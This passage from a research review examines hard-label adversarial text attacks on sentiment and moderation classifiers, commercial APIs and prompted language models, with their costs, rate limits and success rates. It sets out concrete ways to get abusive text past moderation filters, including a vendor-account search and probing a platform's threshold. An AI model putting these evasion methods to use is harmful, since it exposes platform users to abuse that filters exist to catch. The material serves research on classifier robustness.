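| LeapAttack | 73.2% | 10.7% | 77.7% | 7.2% |
| TextHoaxer | 76.1% | 7.2% | 78.3% | 6.2% |
| HQA-Attack | 81.8% | 7.1% | 83.4% | 6.2% |

HQA-Attack scored more than five points higher than TextHoaxer in similarity on both services, though the two changed almost the same number of words. On Alibaba, the share of words changed differed by 0.007 percentage points, which is less than one word over all 100 reviews. HQA-Attack evidently finds closer synonyms. Its texts also had the lowest perplexity under the language model GPT-2, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text. The margin was small, at 244 against 253 for TextHoaxer on Google.

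An earlier experiment suggests how much these figures vary by chance. In *SSPAttack* (2023), Liu, Xu and colleagues attacked the same two services with reviews chosen by the same rule, but with 750 queries. TextHoaxer reached a similarity of 74.8 percent on Google, lower than the 76.1 percent it reached with 350 queries in the later test. Extra queries should not make the attack worse, so a difference of about a point may come from the choice of reviews, the random start or changes at Google, but a five-point lead is probably real. SSPAttack itself scored 80.3 percent on Google and 84.1 percent on Alibaba, too close to HQA-Attack's results to say which method is better.

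The earlier experiment also shows that 350 queries was not a limit set by the services. With 100 reviews and three attacks, the later test needed up to 105,000 queries per service. How many of those are free depends on the product. In January 2026, Alibaba Cloud's *Product introduction* listed 500,000 free calls for one sentiment service that accepts English, enough to run the whole test several times. It listed only 500 for a group of services that includes another such service, enough for one attack on one review. Ye and colleagues mention a similar limit at Microsoft Azure, which gave users 5,000 free requests a month. That is enough for 14 reviews at 350 queries each.

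For the live test, Liu and colleagues report similarity, changed words and perplexity, but not the success rate or the services' accuracy before or after the attack. A reader therefore can't tell how many of the 100 reviews ended up with the wrong label. The results also don't show that Google's model is easier to fool than BERT. HQA-Attack changed 11.1 percent of the words in short reviews against BERT and 7.1 percent against Google, but the live test left out reviews of fewer than 20 words, and changing one word in a ten-word review already gives a rate of 10 percent.

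The test shows that the method runs against a production model whose design, training data and parameters the attacker does not know. This matters because an attack tuned on one model may fail on another. Liu and colleagues used the same two main settings for all their datasets, five synonyms in step 2 and five in step 3. In separate tests on a local model, changing these numbers made little difference to similarity.

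The test provides less evidence about criminal attacks. Like the laboratory tests, it used film reviews, and few attackers would profit from getting those mislabeled. It also did not measure whether the attack would be detected. Sending up to 350 versions of one review from one account leaves an obvious trail, but a sentiment service is meant to process whatever its customers send. A social platform could close the attacker's account for the same behaviour.

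The live test fits one scenario rather well, in which a shop rents Google's classifier to sort its reviews. An attacker who knows this could rent the same classifier, search there for a text that it misclassifies, and send the shop only the finished version, which would look like one ordinary review. The attacker would still have to guess how the shop uses the classifier's output.

### What the queries buy

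Liu and colleagues ran an ablation with WordCNN as the victim model, removing parts of the method and running the rest to find out what each part contributes.

| Version | Short reviews: similarity | Short reviews: words changed | IMDB: similarity | IMDB: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start only | 18.2% | 39.2% | 35.0% | 31.0% |
| Without restoring original words | 74.4% | 12.6% | 72.9% | 17.2% |
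| Without the search for better synonyms | 74.2% | 11.7% | 92.2% | 3.9% |
| Full method | 75.1% | 11.2% | 93.1% | 3.3% |

The table has no accuracy column because the random start determines the accuracy, as in the TextHoaxer experiments. WordCNN classified 76.5 percent of short reviews correctly before the attack, according to Ye and colleagues, and 0.7 percent after it in every version above.

In a 20-word review, the random start changes about eight words. At one query per replacement, this takes about eight of the 1,000 queries, and the attack uses the rest to make the text more similar to the original. In LeapAttack's ablation, similarity on short reviews likewise rises from 18.0 percent after the random start to 68.6 percent at the end.

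Most of that resemblance comes from simple steps. In the third row of the table, the attacker restores original words and then picks random synonyms that keep the label wrong. The transition word and the estimated direction, the most elaborate part of the method, add 0.9 points of similarity on both short reviews and IMDB. They help more on news topics, where similarity rises from 79.3 to 82.7 percent.

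One could object that a text with a similarity of 18 percent and two fifths of its words replaced has probably lost its meaning, so it may not count as an adversarial example. If researchers count only texts with less than a quarter of the words changed, as Yu and colleagues do, the later queries do raise the success rate. An attacker who needs only a wrong label can therefore do without nearly all of the query budget, but one who needs a text that readers take for the original has to use the later queries to refine the random start.

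People mislabelled the altered reviews more often than the originals. Liu and colleagues asked ten volunteers to label 50 short reviews in their original form and after each attack on BERT. The volunteers correctly labelled 94.2 percent of the originals, 82.6 percent of the texts from the genetic attack and 87.4 percent of those from HQA-Attack.

The shared random start alone also determines how well each defence appears to work in such experiments. Under attack, BERT's accuracy on news topics fell to 2.8 percent without a defence, 21.7 percent after training on adversarial examples made with HotFlip, and 12.6 and 18.6 percent with two other defences. These figures are again the same for all four attacks, so the rest of each algorithm has no effect on them.

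Ye and colleagues write that random initialization guarantees the "upper bound" of the success rate. This claim seems too strong, because a better search might find synonym combinations that a random one misses, especially against a hardened model.

### The scores that the services return

The services in the live test do not bear out the claim by Liu and colleagues that most real APIs hide their confidence scores.

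Google's sentiment service returns scores, as Saxena had already noted. In the example in Google Cloud's *Analyzing Sentiment*, the text "Enjoy your vacation!" gets a score of 0.8. A score above zero means positive sentiment and a score below zero means negative. The sample response contains no separate label, so the experimenters must have made the label themselves, presumably from the sign of the score. The service probably worked the same way in 2023, because a 2018 paper already describes Google's scores as running from −1 to 1.

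The reply also contains a score for each sentence, so an attacker can see from a single query which sentence makes a review negative. Saxena's TextDecepter, by contrast, needs a query for every sentence and more for combinations of sentences.

Alibaba offers several sentiment services, and Liu and colleagues name only the platform. One candidate is the service described in Alibaba Cloud's *情感分析(多语言电商)*, which analyzes sentiment in online shopping text in English and four Southeast Asian languages. It returns a label, 1.0 for positive or 0.0 for negative, and a probability, 0.835 in the example. A hard-label attacker would get the label directly but would have to ignore the probability.

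Like the laboratory tests with hidden scores, the live test is therefore not evidence that commercial services show attackers only labels. Two sentiment services are also too few to support or refute a claim about "most real APIs", and moderation services may behave differently.

### TextBugger, an attack that reads the scores

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) made almost the same assumptions about commercial services in *TextBugger*, five years before HQA-Attack, except that their attacker reads confidence scores. Their example is the company ParallelDots, whose sentiment API returned a confidence value for each of three classes.

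TextBugger begins with the sentences. The attacker queries each one separately, drops those whose label differs from that of the whole text, and ranks the rest by confidence. Within these sentences the attacker ranks the words by deletion, as in the toy example. Then the attacker tries five changes on the most important word:

- inserting a space into it
- deleting a letter
- swapping two neighbouring letters
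- replacing a letter with a similar-looking character, such as "o" with "0", or with its neighbour on the keyboard
- replacing the word with a close neighbour in meaning

The attacker keeps whichever change lowers the score most and moves on to the next word. The attack succeeds when the label changes, and it fails if similarity drops to 0.8 or below first.

This experiment produced success rates, unlike the live test of HQA-Attack. On long IMDB reviews, Li and colleagues succeeded in every attack on Amazon and Microsoft, 97.1 percent of attacks on IBM and 70.1 percent of attacks on Google. Attacks on Amazon changed 1.2 percent of the words and took about 5 seconds each, while those on Google changed 1.9 percent and took about 33 seconds each.

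TextBugger is allowed to misspell words and HQA-Attack is not, so the difference between their results cannot be attributed to the scores alone. Misspelling is effective because a model often treats a misspelled word as unknown, but it is easier to undo than replacing a word with a similar one. When Li and colleagues ran the altered texts through a Microsoft spelling checker first, the success rate against Google fell from 70.1 to 22.2 percent on IMDB and from 86.9 to 38.2 percent on short reviews. The checker corrected less than 10 percent of the similar-word substitutions, the kind of change that HQA-Attack relies on. Neither team measured the value of the scores, which would require running attacks with and without them on the same service, with the same permitted changes and number of queries.

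In a test closer to a harmful goal, Li and colleagues also used TextBugger to attack five toxicity detectors with comments from Wikipedia. They got 60.1 percent of the toxic comments past Google's Perspective. Perspective returned only a toxicity score, so here too they had to supply the label, treating a toxicity of 22 percent as 78 percent non-toxic.

The researchers reported their findings to the companies, which replied that they would fix the problems in the next version. A success rate on a live service therefore describes the model running at the time, and later researchers may not be able to reproduce it.

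Li and colleagues also tested whether texts prepared against simple models on their own machines would fool the commercial services. This worked less well than a direct attack. Short reviews prepared against a logistic regression model fooled Microsoft's service in 39.5 percent of cases, compared with 96.8 percent for the direct attack. Toxic comments prepared the same way fooled ParallelDots in 54.3 percent of cases, compared with 82.1 percent. But query limits hardly hinder this method, and it works the same whether the service returns a score, a label or nothing.

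## What five commercial moderation APIs return and charge

Newspapers with comment sections, social networks and chatbot developers can rent a classifier that looks for hate speech, threats and other abuse. These moderation services are a better test of the hard-label setting than sentiment services, because someone who posts abuse has an obvious reason to want it mislabelled. The setting assumes that a service returns only labels and that queries are scarce, and both assumptions are easy to check against moderation services.

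In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues audited five commercial moderation APIs: OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Perspective from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, Google's Natural Language API and Amazon Comprehend. They chose prominent services because nobody has systematically measured how widely companies use each one. Perspective alone handled 500 million requests a day in 2021, and its customers included the New York Times. Between March and August 2024, the researchers sent the five services over five million queries, using four collections of English texts that people had already labeled as hateful or harmless.

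### What comes back from a query

All five services returned a confidence score for each of several content categories. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' claim that most real APIs hide their scores, at least for the services a platform would likely rent for moderation. Google's sentiment service also returns scores.

The audit is from 2024, and two of the five services have since been closing down. At the end of 2026, the outputs look like this:

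| Service | What it returns | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | A yes-or-no flag for the whole text, plus a flag and a score for each of 13 categories | Running |
| Amazon Comprehend | A score for each of 7 categories and an overall toxicity score | Running |
| Google Natural Language | A score for each of 16 categories | Running |
| Azure Content Moderator | Scores for a few categories, such as offensive language, plus a yes-or-no recommendation for human review | Closes March 15, 2027 |
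| Azure AI Content Safety | A severity level for each of four kinds of harm | Replaces Content Moderator |
| Perspective | A score for each of several attributes, such as toxicity, insult and threat | Closes December 31, 2026 |

OpenAI and Azure Content Moderator return labels as well as scores. In the example in OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, a frame from a war film gets a violence score of 0.86 and is flagged for violence, but its graphic violence score of 0.38 doesn't trigger a flag. According to Google Cloud's *Method*, customers can choose a newer version of the model that returns confidence scores and, for some categories, severity scores.

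Of the five APIs, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety comes closest to hiding its scores. It replaces Content Moderator, which Microsoft deprecated in February 2024. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions* describes the old service as making a binary decision for each type of content, while the new one sorts sexual, violent, hateful and self-harm content into several severity levels. An attacker learns less from a level than from a score, because changing a word to make a text slightly milder lowers the score a little but usually leaves the level the same. An attacker still learns more from a level than from a label, because a drop of one level shows that the change helped, even if the platform would still block the text.

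### What scores reveal that labels hide

In one of the audit's experiments, Hartmann and colleagues swapped one word for another in short, harmless sentences and compared the scores. Averaged over the services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 for toxicity and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36. With a decision threshold of 0.5, both sentences would get the same label, so someone who saw only labels would not learn that "Muslim" raises the score.

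In another experiment, they looked for the words responsible for the services' mistakes. They took texts that a service had misclassified, replaced different combinations of words with a neutral placeholder, and sent each version to the service. They then used the changes in the score to compute each word's Shapley value, which is its average contribution to the score over those combinations. Words such as "lucky" and "health" helped push hateful texts below OpenAI's threshold, and "lucky", "protect" and "greatest" did the same at Perspective.

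The auditors' method of explaining errors is similar to the way a score-based attacker ranks words by deleting them. The auditors were able to complete their experiment, which took more than a million queries, many of them near-identical versions of the same text. An attack produces the same kind of traffic.

The auditors also found that many hateful texts got through without any attack. On ToxiGen, a collection of mostly indirect hate speech that a language model helped to write, Amazon missed 51.9 percent of the hateful texts, Microsoft 63.9 percent and Perspective 75.4 percent. Someone who can express hatred indirectly may therefore not need to search for synonyms. The ToxiGen figures are somewhat uncertain because the auditors disagreed with some of its labels, but the services also missed between 22 and 55 percent of the hateful texts in a collection of real posts containing implicit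 hate speech.

### The customer makes the label

A score does not say whether a post should stay up. Unless customers rely on a vendor's ready-made label, they have to decide which categories matter and how high a score is too high. Write s_k(x) for the score of text x in category k, K for the set of categories that a platform cares about, and τ_k for the platform's threshold in category k. The simplest rule is then

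$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \text{block} & \text{if } s_k(x) > \tau_k \text{ for at least one } k \in K \\ \text{allow} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The vendor computes the scores, and the customer chooses K and the thresholds. In Amazon's AWS guide *Trust and safety*, the sentence "You are so obtuse" scores 0.92 as an insult, 0.72 for overall toxicity, and close to zero in the other categories. A platform that blocks insult scores above 0.9 would block the sentence, while a platform that uses the same model but only blocks overall toxicity scores above 0.8 would allow it.

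The vendors mostly leave the choice of threshold to their customers. Google Cloud's *Moderate text* tells customers to test thresholds to find ones that suit their business. It also warns that a score measures how likely a text is to belong to a category, not how severe it is. "The robot punched me" may get a higher score for violence than "The robot slashed me up", though a reader may find the second worse. Hartmann and colleagues found that only Jigsaw, of the five vendors, gave real guidance on choosing thresholds.

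Software that connects a chatbot to these services may also come with a threshold. The simple setting in NVIDIA's *GCP Text Moderation Integration* blocks a user's message if Google's highest risk score is above 0.80. The simple setting in NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API* uses OpenAI's own flag instead.

The audit's error rates depend heavily on the threshold. On ToxiGen, Perspective flagged 1.2 percent of the harmless texts and missed 75.4 percent of the hateful ones, apparently with a threshold of 0.5. Yet its area under the curve was 82.9 percent, which means it scores a random hateful text higher than a random harmless one about 83 percent of the time. A customer who set a lower threshold would catch many more hateful texts but wrongly flag more harmless ones.

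For an attacker, each choice of categories and thresholds therefore creates a different victim model. A success rate "against Perspective" or "against Google" is incomplete unless the researchers state how they turned scores into labels. Hartmann and colleagues also had to convert scores into labels, so they picked the categories that best matched each collection's definition of hate and used the highest score among them.

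### What 1,000 queries cost

Many laboratory attacks allow 1,000 queries per text. Suppose that each query contains 200 characters, or roughly 35 words. At the prices and rate limits in the audit, 1,000 queries would have cost and taken the following:

| Service | Price in the audit | Cost of 1,000 queries | Rate limit | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Free | $0 | 25 per second | 40 seconds |
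| Perspective | Free | $0 | 1 per second | 17 minutes |
| Amazon | $0.0001 per 100 characters | $0.20 | 20 per second | 50 seconds |
| Microsoft, paid tier | $0.40 per 1,000 calls | $0.40 | 10 per second | 100 seconds |
| Google | $0.0005 per 100 characters | $1.00 | 10 per second | 100 seconds |

The real bill can be higher or lower because of minimum charges and free allowances. AWS's *Amazon Comprehend*, the current price page, sets a minimum charge of 300 characters per request. A 200-character query therefore costs as much as a 300-character one, and 1,000 of them cost $0.30. AWS allows up to ten texts in one request, however. If the minimum applies to the request as a whole, an attacker who sends ten versions at a time pays only $0.20. (One worked example on the same page charges for 100-character comments as if there were no minimum.)

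Google rounds each request up to the next 100 characters, which makes no difference here. Google Cloud's *Harga Cloud Natural Language*, an Indonesian version of the price list from 2025, gives the same price as the audit. But the first 50,000 units of 100 characters are free each month, and Google Cloud's *Cloud Natural Language pricing* still lists this allowance in 2026. An attack with 1,000 queries uses 2,000 units, so a customer could attack 25 texts a month for free.

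Microsoft's Content Moderator charges per call of up to 1,024 characters. Its free tier allows one call per second, so 1,000 queries take about 17 minutes. The replacement service charges per text record of up to 1,000 characters, according to Turbo360, which sells software for managing Azure costs. A 200-character query would count as one record.

OpenAI's service is still free, but the limits for free accounts seem tighter than those in the audit. *OpenAI Moderation API*, a blog post from January 2026, lists 250 requests and 10,000 tokens per minute, and 5,000 requests per day. Tokens are pieces of words, averaging about four characters in English. An attack of a thousand 200-character queries would therefore use about 50,000 tokens and take five minutes instead of 40 seconds. The daily limit would allow five such attacks.

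Longer texts cost more. A 215-word IMDB review has about 1,200 characters, so 1,000 queries of that length cost $6.00 at Google and $1.20 at Amazon. The review is also too long for a single call to Content Moderator.

The times in the table assume that the attacker can send many queries at once, but an attack often has to wait for one answer before choosing the next query. HQA-Attack, for example, can test five synonyms in parallel but restores original words one at a time. Zang and colleagues waited one second per answer from Microsoft's API. At that speed, HQA-Attack takes about a quarter of an hour, whatever the rate limit.

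Even so, having to spend one dollar and 15 minutes will not stop someone who wants to get one post past a filter. The limits affect researchers more because they need results for many texts. Hartmann and colleagues say API costs significantly limited their audit, and their word-importance experiment took two weeks of continuous requests to both Perspective and Microsoft. At one query per second, two weeks is enough time for about 1.2 million queries, or 1,200 attacks that each use the full laboratory budget.

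So the fourth premise, that queries are limited, is true of these services only in a weak sense. Their prices and rate limits do not explain a cap of 1,000 queries per text, let alone the 100 that Zhu and colleagues allow. The risk of detection would be a stronger reason for a low cap, but that risk depends on who sees the queries.

### Customers and platform users

In papers on hard-label attacks, it is often unclear whether "user" means a customer of the API or a user of a product built on it. The customer sees the API's response and the product's user sees only what the product shows, though one person can be both.

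The API's customer is usually the platform, which can send any text, gets the scores and pays little for each query. The labels-only premise is therefore false for it. The customer also has little reason to attack, since a newspaper that rents a comment filter may want to test it but gains nothing by getting abuse past it. If the newspaper used a hard-label attack as a test, it would be ignoring the scores it pays for.

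**The user of a platform** sees what happens to their posts but normally gets no scores, so Saxena's narrower claim about finished products holds. But the outcome of a post is often not a label either. Hartmann and colleagues note that besides deleting a post, platforms may hold it temporarily, hide it from children or from certain countries, attach a warning, or stop recommending it. The author might never notice that last change. A human moderator may also have made the decision, in which case the outcome tells the author little about the classifier.

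Every query is also a post, so an attacker who tries 1,000 versions of an insult has to submit them all under some account. In its guide, OpenAI suggests that customers use moderation results to act against accounts that submit flagged content, so the platform may well remove the attacker before the search ends.

The hard-label setting best fits products that check a text immediately and refuse it openly, such as a chatbot that uses NVIDIA's software. The user types a message, the filter blocks it or lets it through, and the user can try again within seconds without publishing anything. A refusal can still be ambiguous, because the chatbot itself may refuse a message that the filter has allowed.

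**A platform user with a vendor account** can combine the two kinds of access, like the attacker who rents the same sentiment classifier as a shop. If a forum filters comments with Google's service, the attacker can use their own Google account to find a wording that scores low, then post only that version to the forum. Google may receive a thousand similar texts, but these might not stand out, because a moderation service processes many insults every day and forums send it many similar comments. A vendor could still look for such patterns.

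The premises hold to different degrees in the three positions:

| Premise | API customer | Platform user | Platform user with a vendor account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is hidden | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The attacker can send any text and read the answer | Yes | Only by submitting it to the platform, and the answer may be late or invisible | Yes at the vendor |
| The answer is only a label | No | At most a label, often less | No at the vendor |
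| Queries are scarce | Hardly | Yes, if failed attempts put the account at risk | Hardly at the vendor, but attempts on the platform are |

No column contains four clear yeses. The usual justification combines a customer, who can send any text, with a platform user, who can't see the scores. The chatbot user comes closest to meeting both conditions, but may be able to send many queries.

An account with the vendor helps an attacker only if they know which service the platform uses and how the platform uses it. The platform might use a different version of the model, combine the scores with other signals such as the age of the poster's account, or split long posts into pieces. Even an attacker who queries the same model can't be sure that the platform's filter will make the same decisions.

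### What an unknown threshold hides

Someone who sees the scores still doesn't know the threshold at which the platform blocks a message. Suppose an attacker rewords a threat until the highest score Google returns for it is 0.70. Google returns the same score whatever the platform's threshold is, but a platform with a threshold of 0.80, NVIDIA's default, would let the message through, and a platform with a threshold of 0.5 would block it.

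Hard-label attacks restore as many original words as they can, so the finished text usually scores only just on the wrong side of the threshold. An attacker who doesn't know the threshold can't tell when restoring another word would make the attack fail. The laboratory attacker can find the threshold by querying but sees no scores, while an attacker with a vendor account sees scores but not the threshold.

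One way the account holder can get around this is to leave a margin, for instance by lowering the score to 0.1, which would be below almost any platform's threshold. That takes more changes to the text, and a threat with many altered words may no longer be frightening.

The attacker can also find the threshold by posting a few texts whose scores they already know and seeing which ones the platform blocks. If a text with a score of 0.5 stays up, the threshold is higher, and the next text should score 0.75. Each post halves the range of possible thresholds, so five posts narrow it to 1/32 of the scale, or about 0.03. In the best case, the attacker needs 1,000 private queries and five public posts, whereas a hard-label attack on the platform itself would need 1,000 public posts.

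The calculation assumes a single threshold, a quick and visible reaction, and no human involvement. Real platforms may violate all three assumptions. If a platform sets separate thresholds for insults and threats, the attacker has to repeat the search for each category the text triggers. A platform that holds posts for human review may respond a day later.

Human review is a further problem for the attacker. Hartmann and colleagues describe systems in which the platform acts automatically on clear cases and sends a moderator only the posts that score close to the threshold. Hard-label attacks are designed to find texts that score in this range, so a moderator would see them. If the attack has preserved the meaning, as intended, the moderator will recognise the abuse, even though laboratory experiments count the text as a success.

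If a platform relies on OpenAI's flag, the threshold is not secret, because anyone with an account can run the same text through the same model and see both the flag and the scores. However, OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model and warns customers that rules based on its scores may need recalibrating, so a text that passes one month may fail the next even if the platform has changed nothing.

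### Perspective in 2017 and at its closure

In 2017, before the first word-level hard-label attacks appeared, Hosseini and colleagues published *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*. They took sample phrases from Perspective's website and misspelled the abusive words or broke them up with dots and spaces, which lowered the toxicity scores to the level of harmless phrases. Perspective showed a score for every attempt, so they could see how far each change moved it, even when a label would not have flipped.

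Perspective has changed a good deal since then, and by the time of the audit it ran on models based on BERT. In a sample of hateful texts that Perspective had missed, only 2 percent of the reasons Hartmann and colleagues recorded were spelling variations, while 24 percent were implicit hate. This suggests that spelling is a minor cause of errors on ordinary hateful text, but it is weak evidence that deliberate misspelling no longer works, since nobody had misspelled those texts to fool Perspective.

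Soon nobody will be able to repeat either study on the live service. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective stopped taking new access requests after February 2026 and will shut down on December 31. Outsiders without an existing account have been unable to use the vendor-account method against a Perspective-based filter for most of the year, although platforms that rely on Perspective have kept receiving scores. Jigsaw explains that AI has evolved and that "there is now less demand for a standalone tool specific to this area". Platforms that need a replacement can rent one of the other services or use a general-purpose language model to judge each post, and that model may well return only a label.

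## Language models used as classifiers

A company can use a general-purpose language model to classify posts instead of training a classifier. It sends the model each post with a prompt, an instruction that lists the classes and asks the model to reply with one of them. Liang and colleagues, for example, asked models to label reviews 0 if negative and 1 if positive, and to "only respond with 0 or 1".

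When a language model is prompted to classify text, the customer may receive only a hard label, in the form of a digit or a word, unlike the customer of a moderation API.

### A label that can change between runs

A language model writes its reply one token at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. A confidence score for the label 1 therefore exists inside the model:

$$s = \frac{P(\text{“1”})}{P(\text{“0”}) + P(\text{“1”})}$$

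If a service returns the token probabilities along with the reply, the customer can compute s and run a score-based attack. Otherwise, the customer has to rely on the label. Two services that run the same model may differ in whether they return the probabilities.

A language model can give different replies to the same text, because services often draw each token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the odds between two tokens are raised to the power 1/T. If a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.55 and "negative" 0.45, it replies "negative" 45 percent of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.1, the temperature that Guo and colleagues used for two of their victim models, it still replies "negative" about 12 percent of the time. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it would almost never give the less likely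 label at that temperature.

Random labels hinder a hard-label attacker, who works close to the threshold, where they are most common. When a new synonym changes the label, the attacker can't be sure that the synonym was the cause, and checking takes another query. But randomness can also inflate the success rate. If an attack stops at the first wrong label, and each of 50 altered texts has a 2 percent chance of getting one by luck, the attack succeeds 64 percent of the time. A lucky label is enough for someone whose post only has to get through once, but not for someone who tests a text on their own account and then submits it elsewhere, where it will be classified again.

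A language model used as a classifier sometimes refuses to answer and so returns no label. Liang and colleagues left such texts out of their results. A platform, however, has to decide whether a refusal blocks the post, and that decision is part of the classifier an attacker faces.

The wording of the prompt also affects how often an attack succeeds. On short film-review sentences, the attack by Liang and colleagues succeeded 53.2 percent of the time with a standard prompt, 46.8 percent when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and 45.1 percent when it gave the model a persona. An attacker with a vendor account can use the same model as the platform but has to guess the prompt, much as they would have to guess a moderation threshold.

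### LimeAttack: ranking words from labels

Three recent attacks try to get by with few queries.

| | LimeAttack | PivotAttack | LBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries per text | 100 | 100 | 50 to 1,000, depending on length |
| Smaller victims | CNN, LSTM, BERT | WordCNN, WordLSTM, BERT, DistilBERT, ALBERT | WordCNN, WordLSTM, BERT |
| Larger victims | GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and three smaller models | Gemma 3 (1 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | LLaMA 2 and Vicuna (7 billion each), GPT-4o |
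| Classification texts | Film reviews, news, Yahoo questions | Film, Yelp and Amazon reviews, Yahoo questions | Film and Yelp reviews, news |
| Hard-label rivals | 4 | 7 | 4 |

Deleting a single word rarely changes the label, so Zhu and colleagues hide several words at once. They borrow the idea from LIME, a method for explaining the decisions of black-box models.

The attacker makes as many versions of the text as it has words, masks a random selection of words in each version, and queries the classifier about all of them. Some versions lose enough words for the label to change. The attacker then fits a linear model to the answers by finding the weights θ that minimise

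$$\sum_i \pi_i \Big( y_i - \theta_0 - \sum_j \theta_j v_{ij} \Big)^2 + \Omega(\theta)$$

Here yᵢ is 1 if version i kept the original label and 0 otherwise, and vᵢⱼ is 1 if word j was visible in that version. The factor πᵢ sets how much each version counts, based on its distance from the original, and Ω penalises models that use many words. If the classifier mostly labels versions without "delightful" negative and versions with it positive, "delightful" gets a large weight. The attacker replaces the words with the largest weights first.

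At each step the attacker keeps ten altered texts. Zhu and colleagues found that keeping a mixture of texts very similar to the original, very dissimilar ones and random ones worked better than keeping the ten most similar. With up to 1,000 queries against BERT on short film reviews, the attack succeeded on 39.3 percent of texts with the mixture and 35.8 percent with the most similar ones. Without the word ranking, the rate fell to 30.1 percent.

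With 100 queries, LimeAttack beat the genetic attack, TextHoaxer, LeapAttack and TextHacker on all four classification datasets and all three smaller victim models, but only by 0.3 to 2.8 percentage points. Against BERT, it succeeded on 29.2 percent of short film reviews, compared with 27.0 percent for the best rival. Ranking the words in long texts also takes many queries. Yahoo questions average 151 words, so testing one masked version per word would exceed the 100-query budget.

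### PivotAttack: words that work together

LimeAttack weights each word separately, as if words contributed independently. Liang and colleagues, who posted PivotAttack in March 2026, object that words often work in combination. For example, one film review begins "It's hard to resist his enthusiasm", which is praise even though "hard" and "resist" each sound negative alone. PivotAttack selected these two words, while LimeAttack selected "even" and "it" from other parts of the review.

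PivotAttack looks for a pivot set, a small group of words S that holds the label in place. The attacker leaves S intact, masks other words at random, and measures how often the label survives:

$$p_S = P\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ keeps every word in } S\big)$$

The set grows one word at a time until p_S exceeds 0.85. In "shaping one great character interaction throughline", "great" alone did not exceed this threshold, but "great" and "character" together did. The attacker then replaces words in the set with synonyms.

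Measuring p_S for many candidate sets takes many queries. To reduce the number, the attacker uses a multi-armed bandit algorithm, which concentrates queries on candidates that are hard to tell apart. Liang and colleagues call this rigorous because the algorithm guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the chosen set's p_S is within ε of the best candidate's. But they set δ to 0.85 and ε to 0.9, which guarantees only a 15 percent chance that the chosen set's p_S, which ranges from 0 to 1, is within 0.9 of the best. PivotAttack may work well, but with these settings it is a heuristic.

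The search for the pivot set may use 80 of the 100 queries. When Liang and colleagues replaced the pivot set with random words in an ablation against WordLSTM, the success rate fell from 50.6 to 46.0 percent on short film reviews and from 16.8 to 13.7 percent on Yelp reviews, so most of the successes did not depend on finding the right pivot set. Against BERT, PivotAttack changed only about one word per review, or 5.9 percent of the words in film reviews, which average 18 words, and 1.0 percent in Yelp reviews, which average 133. The pivot set seems to help mainly by narrowing the attacker's search for that word.

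### LBA: choosing which texts to send

LimeAttack and PivotAttack start from the original text. LBA uses a random start, as the older attacks did, and saves queries by deciding beforehand which texts are worth sending.

The attacker picks one of the changed positions at random, puts in another synonym, and scores the resulting text x′ on their own computer:

$$\pi(x') = A(x') \cdot Q(x')$$

A is high if changes at that position have often gone with a wrong label earlier in the attack. Q rewards similarity to the original, few changed words, correct grammar and fluency, with half of the weight on the number of changed words. The attacker compares x′ with the current text x:

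$$\alpha = \min\left(1,\; r\,\frac{\pi(x')}{\pi(x)}\right)$$

The factor r adjusts for the change in similarity and is close to 1 if that change is small. In that case, a text that scores half as high as the current one has an α of about 0.5. The attacker draws a random number and sends the text only if α is larger than that number. Because the attacker sometimes sends lower-scoring texts, they can revisit a position. The procedure is adapted from Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard method for drawing samples from a distribution that is too complicated to sample directly. In a test on short film reviews, 21.8 percent of the texts sent changed the label when the attacker used Q alone, and 28.8 percent when they also used A.

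Guo and colleagues allow 50, 100 or 150 queries for a short film review and 400, 700 or 1,000 for an IMDB review. They based these budgets on the average number of queries that TextFooler, a score-based algorithm, needs, and not on any provider's prices or rules.

LBA helps most with long texts. With 400 queries per IMDB review against BERT, it changed 4.2 percent of the words, compared with 14.1 percent for TextHoaxer, the best of the other hard-label attacks. On short reviews with 150 queries, LBA and HQA-Attack both reached a similarity of 87.4 percent, though LBA changed fewer words. All the hard-label attacks again had the same success rate because they shared a random start.

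### One attack with three success rates

All three teams ran LeapAttack for comparison against BERT on short film reviews, with 100 queries per text. It succeeded on 26.5 percent of texts in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, 37.6 percent in those by Liang and colleagues, and 93.6 percent in those by Guo and colleagues.

The results probably differ mainly because the papers set different limits on how many words the attack may change, though the three BERT models may also differ. Zhu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it changes less than 10 percent of the words, or at most one word in a 20-word review. Liang and colleagues also cap the share of changed words. Guo and colleagues set no cap, and in their test LeapAttack changed 17.0 percent of the words. LBA's 93.6 percent and PivotAttack's 47.5 percent in the same setting can't be compared either.

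### Results against language models

Zhu and colleagues used 100 short film reviews to attack each of their larger victim models. LimeAttack succeeded on 61 percent against GPT-3 and 25 percent against GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. With so few reviews, each figure could easily be off by nine or ten points, but the gap between the models is much larger. Zhu and colleagues suggest that more accurate models resist attacks better, and GPT-3.5 classified 92 percent of the unaltered reviews correctly, compared with 82 percent for GPT-3.

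Accuracy matters even more for reading the results of Liang and colleagues:

| Victim | Film reviews: accuracy | PivotAttack | Best rival | Yahoo: accuracy | PivotAttack | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.0% | 47.5% | 41.3% | 79.1% | 39.7% | 39.0% |
| Gemma 3, prompted | 71.5% | 62.2% | 60.3% | 19.6% | 88.7% | 87.5% |
| Qwen2.5, prompted | 79.7% | 44.1% | 43.1% | 23.7% | 93.5% | 93.1% |
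| Qwen2.5, trained on the task | 97.0% | 32.1% | 30.0% | 64.0% | 46.2% | 45.8% |

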